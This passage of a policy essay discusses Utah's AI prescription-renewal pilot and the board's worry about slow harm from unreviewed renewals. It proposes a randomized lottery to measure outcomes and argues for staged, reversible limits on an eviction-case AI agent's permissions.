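Other mistakes stay hidden for much longer. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend Doctronic's programme. They warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that renewals often need individual judgement about side effects, overdue tests and changes in the patient's condition. The state refused to suspend the programme because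 a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

That addressed the worry about immediate danger better than the worry about slow harm. A reviewing physician who works from the information the AI collected may make the same mistake and approve an unsuitable drug. Even if the two agreed in 10,000 cases, that wouldn't reveal the problem, but following patients for a year might.

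A lottery could satisfy much of both arguments. For each new group of drugs, Utah could offer AI renewals to half of the eligible applicants and leave the rest with their usual physicians for a year. Researchers could compare how many in each half kept taking their medicine and how many went to hospital. Half of the applicants would get the service at once, and the state would learn whether it helped. The lottery would have to take place before everyone has the service, because afterwards there would be no comparison group.

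How quickly the boundary should move also depends on the action. An agent handling eviction cases could start collecting documents from a new source after a short test, because a lawyer can still correct a mistake. It should discuss terms with landlords only after a trial that measures what tenants end up paying. It should not accept settlements on its own until there is strong evidence about final outcomes, and then only if the law allows it and someone is responsible for the result.

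Narrowing the agent's role should usually take less evidence than widening it. One missed deadline with a clear cause in the software is enough to stop the agent from calculating deadlines until someone fixes the fault. A new model, a change in court rules or a sudden drop in completed handoffs should also prompt a fresh check. The developer should set these conditions before launch, when less money and pride are at stake.

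When a stage is taken away from an agent, someone also has to look after the people who are already partway through it. Utah can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, and a patient with three days of pills left would then need a physician that week. A developer that withdraws an eviction agent's drafting stage should first find lawyers for the tenants whose court answers are due.
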